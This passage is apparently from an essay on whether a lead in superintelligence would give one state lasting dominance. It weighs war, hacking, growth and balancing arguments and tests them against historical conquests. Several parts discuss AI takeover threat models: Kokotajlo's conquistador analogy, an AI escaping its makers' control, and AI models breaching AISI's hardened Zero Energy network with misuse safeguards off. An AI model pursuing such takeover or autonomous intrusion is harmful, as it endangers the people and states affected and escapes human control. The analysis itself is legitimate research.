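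| Losses, by Aschenbrenner's figures | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | 292 | 20,000 to 50,000 |
| Tanks | 31 | more than 3,000 |

Aschenbrenner attributed the US-led coalition's victory over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

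A lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30 only if military technology advanced ten times as fast as it used to. Aschenbrenner expected a century of military progress in under a decade, which is at least that fast. METR measured a speed-up of about twofold, and that was in AI research, which doesn't require building and testing weapons.

The analogy also equates inventions with weapons that trained soldiers already have. The coalition had spent decades manufacturing its equipment and practising with it. A state that designed a better aircraft in a week would still have to build hundreds of them, so Aschenbrenner's argument depends on robot factories as well as intelligent machines.

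Technology may not have decided the Gulf War by itself. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that the coalition's losses were so low because it used advanced weapons against badly trained Iraqi troops who made serious mistakes. He thought a more skilful Iraqi army would have inflicted far heavier losses on the coalition, even if neither side's equipment had been different. A lead in AI might therefore matter less against a competent enemy, unless AI could also replace military skill.

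In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition wanted only to free Kuwait. Saddam Hussein remained in power for another 12 years. The war is strong evidence that a side with a technological lead can win battles with few losses, but dominance requires controlling what the loser does afterwards.

### New weapons and autonomous forces

Aschenbrenner imagined swarms of autonomous drones, robot armies, advanced biological weapons, other new weapons of mass destruction and impenetrable missile defences. Such forces would need few soldiers, so casualties and disobedience would restrain a dominant power less.

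This route needs designs that work outside a simulation, factories to produce them in quantity, and enough secrecy to stop rivals preparing a defence. Against a nuclear state it also needs near-perfect reliability. Aschenbrenner illustrated what superior defences can do with an Iranian attack on Israel, in which Israel and its allies intercepted 99 per cent of 300 missiles. At the same rate, three of 300 nuclear missiles would get through. He recognised that unknown scientific limits and practical frictions could slow everything down, but thought that a billion superintelligent scientists would not need godlike inventions to win, a claim that has not yet been tested.

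### Cyber operations

Hacking requires no factories, so it is the route to dominance best suited to a lead of only a few months. Aschenbrenner suggested that the first superintelligences might be able to shut down other countries' militaries before being widely deployed themselves.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

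The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to obtain the key to an administrator's account in the fictional company's research division. They formed and tested hypotheses about the defences and built their own tools. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, although AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

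Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the test's limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. One important Windows defence was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A badly configured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

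Real attacks have changed less than the test might suggest. The centre recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but the attackers exploited familiar weaknesses. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026).

To dominate others by hacking, a state would have to disable many military networks at once, including some not connected to the internet, and keep them disabled despite their owners' repairs. It would also need to know beforehand that the attack would work, since a partial success would invite retaliation. Zero Energy doesn't show that a state could do any of this. The low cost it reports even suggests that dominance would be harder to keep, because if an attack costs $168, a poor state that obtained a similar model could afford thousands. The advantage would go to whoever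 could keep the best models from everyone else.

### Out-producing everyone else

A leader might achieve dominance without attacking anyone if its economy became large enough. Aschenbrenner thought robots could automate physical work and raise growth to tens of per cent a year, so that the leaders' output would far exceed everyone else's within a decade. Hadshar calls this "outgrowing the world" and notes that, on a naive calculation, a country that kept growing faster than the rest would end up with over 99 per cent of resources.

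How far a leading country could pull ahead depends heavily on how long it keeps growing faster than the others. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output grows by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. It would have about 77 per cent of world output after ten years and 99 per cent after 24 or 25. Throughout that period it would have to keep its AI from spreading and find enough energy, minerals and machinery. Other countries would see what was happening and could refuse to supply it. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to build factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors because powerful AI needs all of these to be most useful.

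Even a country with 99 per cent of world output could be vulnerable to a poor country's nuclear missiles, although it could afford far more defences against them.

### Intelligence and persuasion

AI could also improve a state's knowledge of its rivals. In the bargaining example at the start, the weak side gained from a threat only if the strong side thought the weak side might carry it out. A state leading in AI that could read a rival's communications and predict its decisions would know which threats were bluffs and could ignore them. But if it learned that a threat was real, it would have more reason to make concessions, so better knowledge would lead to dominance only if the weaker side had no real way to do harm.

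Hadshar also considers whether superhuman strategy and persuasion could lead others to give up power voluntarily, or whether a group could use AI to build a military force in secret. She describes these possibilities as even closer to science fiction than an automated coup. For persuasion to work on that scale, rival leaders would have to keep listening to an adversary's AI, or to advisers it had influenced, while they gave up their means of resistance. Using AI-written propaganda to divide a country's voters or slow its government's response seems easier, and the leader in AI could then seek dominance by another route.

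### Acting first and staying ahead

A leader with a decisive advantage could threaten or attack every other advanced AI programme until none was left. Bostrom calls this outcome a singleton, a world order with a single highest authority that can prevent any threat to its supremacy. Aschenbrenner preferred a deal in which the United States, once it was clear that it would win, would offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits, and China would accept limits on its own AI. China would have a strong reason to agree because it would fare so badly without a deal. But it would have to trust a promise that the United States could later break with few consequences.

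The leader would find it difficult to time its move, because rivals can still retaliate if it acts too soon and may catch up if it waits too long. It would also have to judge its advantage before anyone had used its weapons in war.

The claim that dominance would last is the most speculative step in the argument. The leader would need to detect secret AI projects anywhere in the world for as long as it wished to rule, and to keep its own AI systems obedient. Amadori and colleagues add that it is unclear whether a state that won the race could remain stable internally. A coup or civil war might end its dominance even if no foreign rival could challenge it.

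### A model of the race

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by the same group, examines how states would behave if much of this reasoning were correct. It assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development. It also assumes that once AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, a country's important capabilities all depend on how good its best AI is at improving AI. The leader's advantage can then only grow, so the superpowers race for superintelligence.

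A race between superpowers to build advanced AI has three possible endings. One superpower may win and dominate everyone else. Humans may lose control of the AI and go extinct or permanently lose power. Or a superpower that is falling behind may attack the leader's AI programme while it still can, starting a major war. Such an attack becomes likely if progress is predictable, or if the leader cannot hide how far ahead it is.

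In the model, middle powers can do little about any of this. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a programme by withholding supplies, but the superpowers could probably replace those supplies within a few years. A nuclear-armed middle power could threaten retaliation, but it would struggle to define exactly when it would act, and it would have no smaller penalty to impose first.

The remaining option, which the group calls the "Vassal's Wager", is for a middle power to ally itself with one superpower and hope it wins. The patron would have to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a great-power war and then respect its ally's sovereignty when nothing forced it to. If each of these had a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the wager would pay off about one time in four. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate that a country can back a likely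 winner and still face poor odds.

The model's pessimistic conclusions depend mostly on the assumption that AI research ability decides everything else. If military power also depends on factories, trained forces or access to materials, other actors have more time and more to bargain with. The treatment of suppliers is weak even if the model's assumptions are right. If a lead of months can settle the race, a supplier that can delay one side for several years may decide who wins. That gives the supplier considerable leverage, but unless it could delay both sides, it would be using that leverage to choose which side would dominate it.

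The belief that superintelligence brings dominance is dangerous whether or not it is true, because it gives a government that holds it a reason to race and to attack a rival that is ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI that escaped its makers' control might itself become the dominant power.

The group also considers what happens if progress stalls before AI can automate its own research. No single factor would then determine the outcome, and the group offers no detailed forecast. But middle powers could still lose much of their diplomatic leverage if companies based in the superpowers automated large parts of their economies.

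## The view that dominance gets checked

People who doubt that a lead in AI would bring lasting dominance usually accept that AI will change research and war, but they expect the leader to run into limits. Other states would combine against it, new technology would take years to put to use, defeated people would refuse to obey, and factories and institutions would slow everything down. All four limits have restrained powerful states before, but each depends on conditions that advanced AI could remove.

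### Balancing

A state balances when it arms itself or allies with others to offset a stronger state. In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz explained why he expected this to recur. No authority stands above states, so no state can be sure that its friends will not become enemies. Even a dominant state that acts with restraint worries weaker ones, because they cannot know how it will behave later. They therefore try to become stronger or find allies, as European states did against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Waltz added that dominant powers tend to weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad.

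In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), Stephen Walt argued that states balance against threats more than against power alone. A strong state is more threatening if it is nearby, has forces suited to attack or seems aggressive. Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states joined forces against a threatening power more often than they sided with it. His theory helps explain why so many rich countries allied with the United States, which was the strongest state but was far away and seemed less dangerous than the Soviet Union. Distance would reassure countries less if the strongest state's main weapon were software, which can reach any country equally fast.

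Waltz admitted he could not say when a new balance would form. In 2000 he thought the most likely new great powers were China, Japan and either the European Union or a coalition led by Germany, with Russia following much later. He also expected Japan to acquire nuclear weapons. A quarter century later, only China has become a serious rival to the United States, and Japan still has no nuclear weapons.

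Balancing often fails partly because states leave it to others. Suppose ten equal states could restrain a leader by spending 100 in total, and each would benefit by 20 before subtracting its own spending. If all ten share the spending equally, each gains 10. A state that stays out while the other nine pay gains the full 20, so every state is tempted to stay out unless the coalition would fail without it. Brooks and Wohlforth note in *World Out of Balance* (2008) that NATO overcame this problem during the Cold War because the United States led the alliance and could bear the burden of its allies' free riding. A coalition against the United States would have no such leader.

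Some states side with the stronger power instead, which political scientists call bandwagoning. Walt thought they did so mainly out of weakness or for lack of allies. Randall Schweller, in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), argued that many do it for gain, as Italy did when it attacked France in June 1940, with the French army already collapsing. An AI leader could buy support by offering cheap access to its best models. But according to Wikisum's summary of Walt's book, the stronger partner must make a sacrifice to show that it will not turn on the weaker one, whereas states allied against a common threat are already defending themselves. The "Vassal's Wager" described earlier has the same weakness.

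### When a lead is too large to balance

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth rejected the prediction that American dominance would soon provoke a counterweight. He and Stephen Brooks later argued that balancing theory explains how states try to stop a rival from becoming dominant, but explains little once the rival has succeeded. While other states can still catch a rising state, each increase in its power gives them more reason to try. Past a certain threshold, each increase gives them less reason, because catching up takes more resources and is less likely to work.

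By their figures, the American share of military spending by the major powers rose from 47 per cent in 1991 to 66 per cent in 2006, but no coalition formed against the United States. Its potential challengers were close to one another and an ocean away from it, so each had more reason to arm against its neighbours than against the United States.

Events since then suggest that a large lead can deter hostile alliances without making the leader's position permanent. By Brooks and Wohlforth's figures, the United States spent almost 11 times as much on its military as China in 2006. By 2024 it spent about three times as much, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. China's economy grew so fast that the country narrowed the gap while keeping military spending at around 2 per cent of its output or less. According to a reply to Brooks and Wohlforth on the website of CISSM,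 a research centre at the University of Maryland, Washington's own behaviour shows that it faces growing pressure from rivals, even with a defence budget close to $1 trillion.

The United States may already be further past the threshold in AI computing power than it ever was in military spending. On Epoch AI's October 2026 figures, a coalition of every other country, including China, would have only 28 per cent of the world total. China's rise in military power depended on decades of faster growth than the leader's. A country behind in AI may be unable to repeat this, because advanced AI might give the leader the fastest growth of all.

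Balancing also takes time. Walt warned in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) that states risk their survival if they do not curb a potential hegemon "before it becomes too strong". If a state gained a decisive lead within months, or in secret, it could become too strong to curb before other states had agreed that there was a threat.

Nuclear weapons further complicate the prediction that dominance gets checked. Nuno Monteiro argues in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) that they could make a world with one dominant power durable, depending on the strategy that power chooses. A nuclear-armed state that feels safe from conquest has less reason to spend money counterbalancing the dominant power. Nuclear weapons therefore limit what the dominant power can do to other states, but may also reduce those states' efforts to catch up.

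Weaker states can also prepare to manage without the leader, even if they don't try to match it. Christopher Layne, in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), called this "leash-slipping". The current version is AI sovereignty, a country's attempt to control the chips, data centres and models it depends on. Segal doubts that most middle powers can achieve it. But a country would be less dominated if it had a model good enough to keep its hospitals and ministries running after a foreign supplier cut it off, even if that model was not the best.

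### Spreading a technology and using it well

Armed forces need more than access to a new technology to use it successfully. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that successful adoption depends on the financial cost and on how much the military must change as an organisation, including its training, its career paths and its idea of what it is for. The financial cost is lower if each unit is cheap and civilian industry already makes the underlying technology.

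Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but its navy long treated carriers as support for battleships. The American and Japanese navies reorganised more thoroughly around carriers and overtook the British. Carriers were expensive and disruptive, so few other countries followed. Newcomers have the advantage when an innovation is cheap but disruptive. Horowitz found that recently founded militant groups took up suicide bombing more readily than older ones with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA.

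Developing a frontier model costs billions of dollars, but copying one costs very little. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz expected military AI to spread quickly if it stayed close to commercial technology, giving the first country to use it only a brief advantage. He expected systems with purely military uses to spread more slowly, so his theory does not always favour the weak. A follower also has to reorganise to use the technology, and it may do this less well than the leader.

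Jeffrey Ding applied a similar idea to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studied general-purpose technologies, which nearly every industry can use, and argued that a country gains more by spreading them than by inventing them. Spreading them takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemical research, but the United States became the leading economy as machine tools and standardised parts spread across its industries. A century later Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but did not overtake the United States, which made better use of computers throughout its economy.

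The electrification of factories shows why this takes so long. In a presentation on *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan uses it as an analogy for AI, whose effects he expects to unfold over decades. Factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine, so they gained little. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory around the flow of work. That required new buildings, new skills and managers who understood what had become possible.

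Segal reports that middle powers hope using AI well will matter as much as inventing it. Ding's history offers some support for this, but it covers only three industrial revolutions, and the winner in each was already a major economy. The United States could also lead in both inventing and using AI. Ding thought it was better placed than China to spread AI through its economy.

The difficulty of adopting new technology would stop protecting followers if AI did the adopting. A navy that reorganises must persuade its officers to give up the ships on which they built their careers, but a new force of machines under AI command would have no such officers. AI systems might also staff new companies from the start, so a shortage of engineers would not matter. Only the financial cost would remain, which the leader would probably be best able to pay. A model that can break into a rival's military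 network might not need to spread through the economy.

### Winning battles and getting obedience

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) argues that even a perfectly intelligent commander could not count on easy victories, partly because competent enemies make themselves unpredictable. Suppose a defender can place its reserves behind either of two mountain passes, and an attacker can get through only at the undefended one. If the defender tosses a coin to choose and hides the result, even an AI with the best possible plan will succeed only half the time. Weisiger argues that Germany's conquest of France in 1940 also depended on luck, since quicker French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army.

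The argument works only while the defender can hide its reserves. A leader whose AI found them would not have to guess where to attack, and one with enough machines could attack both passes at once. Weisiger accepts that AI might make the battlefield transparent or overwhelm local defences with drones. He replies that each innovation becomes a target for countermeasures. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. The leader would keep losing equipment, so the rate at which it could produce replacements would limit what its AI could achieve.

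Weisiger thinks the leader's best chance of far outperforming people is in cyber operations, but he expects existing protections to limit the damage. The AI Security Institute's later Zero Energy test makes that expectation less certain, although it did not cover his main example, systems not connected to outside networks. He also concedes that AI would widen the gap between forces that had adopted it and unprepared ones. Most of the world's armed forces would be unprepared, so his case for limited gains applies mainly to wars between advanced militaries.

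Weisiger's argument about what happens after victory applies to more countries. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq because too few local people ran ministries, served in the police and rejected the insurgents, not because its army was too weak. He doubts that AI propaganda could persuade people to act against their core interests, and it might even strengthen their resistance if they suspected it came from the enemy.

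Machines could change this by replacing occupying troops. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual noted that most recommendations called for 20 to 25 troops and police per 1,000 residents. For a country of 40 million people, that means at least 800,000, more than almost any state could keep abroad for years. Robots could fill those roles, and AI could watch every street and read every message. People might still hate such an occupation, but they would find it much harder to organise against it.

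Even without robots, a leader may not need much obedience. If it only wants rivals to stop building AI, it could destroy their data centres and watch for new ones, which in Schelling's terms is brute force rather than coercion. It would not need anyone's help to run the country, whereas a conqueror that wants a functioning, friendly government needs the people it has conquered to cooperate.

### Bottlenecks outside the AI

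Narayanan and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor are the best-known advocates of the view that AI's effects will be slow even if its abilities improve quickly. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) divides the path from invention to social change into four stages. Researchers improve a model, companies build products from it, people learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can happen. American air traffic control, for instance, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the consequences of failing to modernise it.

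They answer the dominance doctrine by arguing that many limits on AI lie outside the AI. A system that redesigns itself may get better, but that doesn't give it a licence to fly aircraft or earn it a hospital's trust. Their argument can therefore still hold if AI improves faster than they expected. They wrote in 2025 that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. METR's evidence that AI has since roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic makes that judgement look too confident, but it does not show that hospitals or armies can put the results to use any faster.

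They also doubt that AI will be much better than trained people at everything that matters for power. They predict that it will not be meaningfully better at geopolitical forecasting than good human teams equipped with simple tools. Elections and wars depend heavily on chance, and such teams may already be close to the limit of what anyone can predict. If so, a leader's AI would be less able to tell which of its rivals' threats were bluffs.

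The RAND commentary *What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important as What It Can* (2025) applies similar reasoning to geopolitics. Such technology needs enormous infrastructure, investment and skilled labour, followed by repeated failure and correction. Adding a computer to a chain of command can also make decisions worse. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew misread an advanced combat system with a poorly designed display. Despite these limits, RAND expects AI to reinforce existing power, with the United States and China setting conditions that smaller countries mostly have to accept.

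Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that attackers can avoid many of these delays. A hospital must test new software, train its staff and satisfy regulators, but someone attacking the hospital does not. Their separate argument about misuse is that defenders can use the same tools. Programs that search for software flaws have long done some of this work better than any unaided person, and they became standard defensive tools because they were freely available and defenders had better access to their own systems. But this precedent offers little reassurance to a country whose rival keeps the best models to itself. Kapoor and Narayanan expect rivals to match frontier abilities within months, so their case depends on how long a lead lasts.

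Bottlenecks would also matter less if a government could override them. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, considers the races between AI companies and between the two superpowers essentially unregulated, with only financial and physical constraints. A government that feared losing could suspend planning rules for data centres and give its armed forces systems that would not meet a hospital's standards. Chip factories and power stations would still take time to build, so the physical limits would probably last longer than the institutional ones, at least until robots could do most of the building.

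### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that a modern force can crush an unprepared one, but they disagree about how much time others would have to respond and what the leader would still need from them. A new model, whether better or disappointing, does little to settle the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even from rapidly improving AI.

| Disputed point | Those who expect lasting dominance | Those who expect it to be checked |
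|---|---|---|
| Warning | The leader pulls away within months, perhaps in secret | Others notice and have years to respond |
| Followers' lag | It grows as AI improves itself | It stays short because rivals copy or rediscover methods |
| Adoption | AI reorganises forces and companies, or replaces them | People and institutions must change, which takes decades |
| Production | Robots quickly build weapons and more robots | Energy, materials and factories set the pace |
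| What the leader needs | Mainly that others stop competing | Cooperation that force cannot reliably secure |
| Power to hurt | The leader can disable or intercept the weaker side's weapons | Enough weapons survive, nuclear ones above all |

The four possible checks on a leader are not independent. If AI could improve itself and run factories at great speed, others would have less time to form alliances, and the leader would need fewer people to adopt its inventions and would overcome shortages sooner. Balancing, adoption and bottlenecks would then probably fail together. Popular resistance and nuclear retaliation depend less directly on speed, though machine occupiers or near-perfect defences could weaken them too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar risk for their own position. They see their position and the belief in imminent superintelligence as rival accounts of how technology changes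 the world. They think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than by a little.

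## What past gaps in technology did and did not decide

If a lead in technology usually produces lasting dominance, the better-armed side in past wars should usually have won and kept what it gained. If opponents usually limit that dominance, the better-armed side should often have failed, or the losers should have caught up. Selected wars can support either prediction, so a fair test must include defeats of the better-armed side as well as its famous conquests.

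Many of the numbers for such wars are rough, especially for armies that left no written records. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) gives figures for the forces at Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, and for Pizarro's band in Peru.

| War or battle | Better-armed side | Other side | Dead | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malacca, 1511 | about 1,100 Portuguese and Indian troops | perhaps 20,000 | 28 Portuguese; defenders unknown | Portugal held the port until 1641 |
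| Tenochtitlan, 1521 | about 1,000 Spaniards, 80,000 to 200,000 local allies | 80,000 to 300,000 | hundreds of Spaniards over the whole war; perhaps 100,000 or more Aztecs | Spain ruled Mexico until 1821 |
| Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 Spaniards | several thousand attendants, with an army nearby | no Spaniards; 2,000 or more Incas | Spain ruled most of Peru until 1824 |
| First Opium War, 1839–42 | about 19,000 British and Indian soldiers and sailors | about 200,000 | 69 British in battle, many more from disease; up to 20,000 Chinese killed or wounded | Foreign powers kept privileges in China until the 1940s |
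| Adwa, 1896 | about 17,700 Italian and Eritrean troops | about 100,000 | about 6,000 on the Italian side; at least 4,000 Ethiopians | Ethiopia stayed independent until 1936 |
| Omdurman, 1898 | 25,800 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops | about 50,000 | 48 on the British side; about 11,000 Sudanese | Britain controlled Sudan until 1956 |
| Vietnam, 1965–73 | up to 543,000 Americans, plus allies | 256,000 North Vietnamese regulars in 1965, plus guerrillas | 58,000 Americans; 1.1 million communist troops since 1954, by Hanoi's count | North Vietnam took the South in 1975 |

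### Mexico and Peru

The Spaniards had steel, horses and a few guns, and the Aztecs and Incas had none of these. Steel armour stopped most stone-edged weapons, and a few dozen horsemen could break up infantry on open ground. Tenochtitlan stood on an island in a lake, so Hernán Cortés's men built 13 small ships and armed them with cannon. The ships overcame some 400 Aztec boats and cut the city off from food and fresh water.

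A year earlier, in June 1520, the Aztecs had driven Cortés out of the city in a single night and killed several hundred of his men, despite Spanish steel and horses. The survivors took refuge in Tlaxcala, a state that had fought the Aztecs for generations. Tlaxcala and other discontented cities then supplied nearly all the soldiers for the siege. Before the siege began, smallpox killed the new Aztec emperor and left many defenders dead or too weak to fight. It killed Cortés's allies too, but most Spaniards were immune because they had survived it as children.

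Tlaxcala sided with the Spaniards against the Aztecs, as Walt's theory of alliances predicts, because the Aztecs were a close and proven threat and the Spaniards were few. Cortés could not have taken the Aztec capital without Tlaxcala, but he needed it much less once the capital had fallen. Kokotajlo notes that the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took over the whole region. Tlaxcala kept its own council and some privileges, which was more than the Aztecs got, but it had helped replace a local empire with a far stronger one.

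In Peru an epidemic, probably smallpox, had killed the Inca ruler a few years before Francisco Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the throne. The winner, Atahualpa, came to meet Pizarro at Cajamarca with thousands of mostly unarmed attendants. Pizarro's men ambushed them and captured Atahualpa. His generals held back while he was a hostage because the empire took its orders from him alone.

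The Incas learned from this. In 1536 they besieged Cuzco and wiped out several Spanish relief columns in narrow mountain valleys, where horses could not charge. The Spaniards held the city with the help of native allies, but an independent Inca state survived in the forest until 1572. In Chile, the gap in technology closed within a generation. The Mapuche learned to fight on captured horses and to stop cavalry with long pikes. They killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept most of their land until the 1880s, when the Chilean army came with modern rifles, railways and the telegraph.

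### Portuguese ships and Asian empires

Portugal's advantage in the Indian Ocean was its ships, which had strong hulls and heavy guns and could destroy much larger fleets of lighter vessels. Between 1510 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque used these ships to take Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three ports that much of the region's trade passed through. Firearms alone cannot explain his success, since Malacca's defenders had plenty of cannon. He also had local help from Timoji, a Hindu privateer who urged him to attack Goa and supplied men, and from Chinese merchants who lent him boats at Malacca. He failed at Aden in 1513, when his scaling ladders broke, and Chinese fleets drove Portuguese ships away from Guangdong in 1521 and 1522.

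In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman draws on such cases to dispute the view, held by many historians, that constant war in Europe produced the drilled infantry, artillery and new fortresses that let Europeans conquer other continents. He argues that the Europeans who went overseas before 1800 were mostly small bands of adventurers and trading companies, who rarely fought in that way. In Asia they survived by deferring to rulers with far larger armies, who drew their wealth from land and cared little who controlled the sea. When the English East India Company went to war with the Mughal Empire in the 1680s, it lost, and had to beg the emperor's pardon and pay a fine.

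On this account, the Portuguese dominated the sea, which their strongest neighbours did not much want. An AI leader that dominated only computer networks could be in a similar position, although modern states depend on their networks far more than the Mughals depended on the sea.

### Conquistadors as precedents for an AI takeover

Kokotajlo uses Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque to argue that a small group with a modest technological lead can subdue a much larger population within a few years, if it is also good at strategy, diplomacy and deceit. He was responding to the view that an AI, or a group using one, could take over the world only if it was stronger than everyone else combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called this view a simplistic model of how military takeovers work, and said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

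Critics answered that disease was the main reason Europeans conquered the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that Europeans brought no such plague to Asia. But Albuquerque took trading ports, and successful raids on ports are common in history. The reply also weakens Kokotajlo's case, because if Europeans had the same steel and better ships in Asia and conquered so little there, steel and ships can't have been enough in Mexico.

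Kokotajlo also chose three successes. Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men and similar equipment, and four survived. Kokotajlo admitted that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. They do refute the claim he was arguing against. Cortés, who was never stronger than all the peoples of Mexico together, only needed to be useful to some of them until the strongest had fallen. A company or state with a lead in AI could play its rivals against one another in the same way.

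### Steamships, quinine and machine guns

By the mid-nineteenth century Europeans had a much broader lead. Daniel Headrick argued in *The Tools of Empire* (1981) that new technology made conquest cheap enough to be worth attempting. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, cites him in noting that steamships and quinine extended European military reach. A British expedition up the Niger in 1841 lost about a third of its Europeans, mostly to malaria. In 1854 the crew of another steamer took quinine every day on the river, and every European came back alive.

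Steam power helped the British fight on China's rivers in the First Opium War. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer of the East India Company, could float in about six feet of water and move against wind and current, so it could attack forts and junks in rivers that larger warships could not enter. In 1842 steamers towed the British fleet up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang. There the British blocked the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, and the emperor's officials agreed to terms within weeks.

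Britain also needed Indian troops and a demand that the emperor could accept. It wanted open ports, Hong Kong and money, all of which he could grant while keeping his throne. This was coercion in Schelling's sense, since nobody in London proposed to govern China. Britain's advantage was large but not complete. In 1859 Chinese gunners at the Dagu forts repelled a British attack, inflicting more than 400 casualties. The British returned the next year with the French and a much larger army, and took Beijing. China was building its own steamships by the end of the 1860s, but it still lost a war to Japan in 1895.

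At Omdurman, General Kitchener's army had magazine rifles, artillery, gunboats and dozens of Maxim machine guns. The opposing Sudanese army charged across open ground in daylight, and few of its men got within a few hundred metres of Kitchener's line.

Fifteen years earlier, the Mahdi's followers had destroyed an Egyptian army of about 10,000 men, which had modern rifles and artillery. Its British commander had marched it into dry country without secure supplies, and only a few hundred men survived. Kitchener took more than two years over his campaign and built a railway across the Nubian Desert to carry food, ammunition and gunboats in sections. More than half of his soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese. Machine guns kept his losses at Omdurman low, but he could not have got his army there without the railway.

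Headrick and Sharman mostly write about different centuries, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. Around 1500 Europeans led in shipbuilding and a few weapons, and they conquered little outside the Americas. By 1890 they led in transport, medicine, weapons and industry, and they divided up most of Africa within a generation. Sharman adds that this dominance was short for an empire, and that Europeans later lost colonial wars even though their technological lead was as great as ever. This history does not support the expectation that a lead in AI would bring dominance unless that lead would be broad, improving factories and logistics as well as weapons.

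### Adwa and Meiji Japan

Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia closed much of the gap with Italy by buying weapons. By 1896 most of his soldiers carried rifles, which he had obtained from French and Russian suppliers and from Italy itself when it still hoped to make him a client. The Italian commander sent his brigades forward at night in separate columns with a poor map. By morning they were too far apart to help one another, and the Ethiopians defeated them one at a time. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's independence.

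Menelik's success depended on divisions among Europeans, some of whom would sell him arms, on an army that could feed itself far from home for months, and on his opponent's mistakes. By 1935 the gap in technology had opened again, and Mussolini attacked with aircraft, mustard gas and hundreds of thousands of troops. Britain and France had refused to sell arms to either side, which hurt Ethiopia much more than Italy, and Addis Ababa fell within eight months. British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out in 1941.

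Japan closed the gap more thoroughly. American warships arrived in 1853, and over the next five years Japan accepted treaties it had no means of refusing, which limited its tariffs and exempted foreigners from its courts. In 1863 a British squadron shelled Kagoshima, the capital of the powerful Satsuma domain. Satsuma responded by buying British ships and weapons, and its leaders helped overthrow the shogun in 1868. The new Meiji government hired thousands of foreign experts, introduced conscription and abolished the privileges of the samurai. When some samurai rebelled in 1877, the conscript army defeated them.

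In 1905 Japan's British-built battleships destroyed most of a Russian fleet at Tsushima, for the loss of three torpedo boats and 117 men. Catching up had taken 52 years, a government willing to crush its own warrior class, and foreign powers that competed to supply it. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces will likewise depend mainly on how well they assimilate it. After catching up, Japan used its new strength against a weaker neighbour, annexing Korea in 1910.

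### The American atomic monopoly

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the first US nuclear test to 16 July 1945 and the first Soviet test to 29 August 1949. In between, the United States was the only nuclear power. This is the closest precedent for what people who expect AI dominance have in mind, because one state held a revolutionary weapon and knew that its lead would end.

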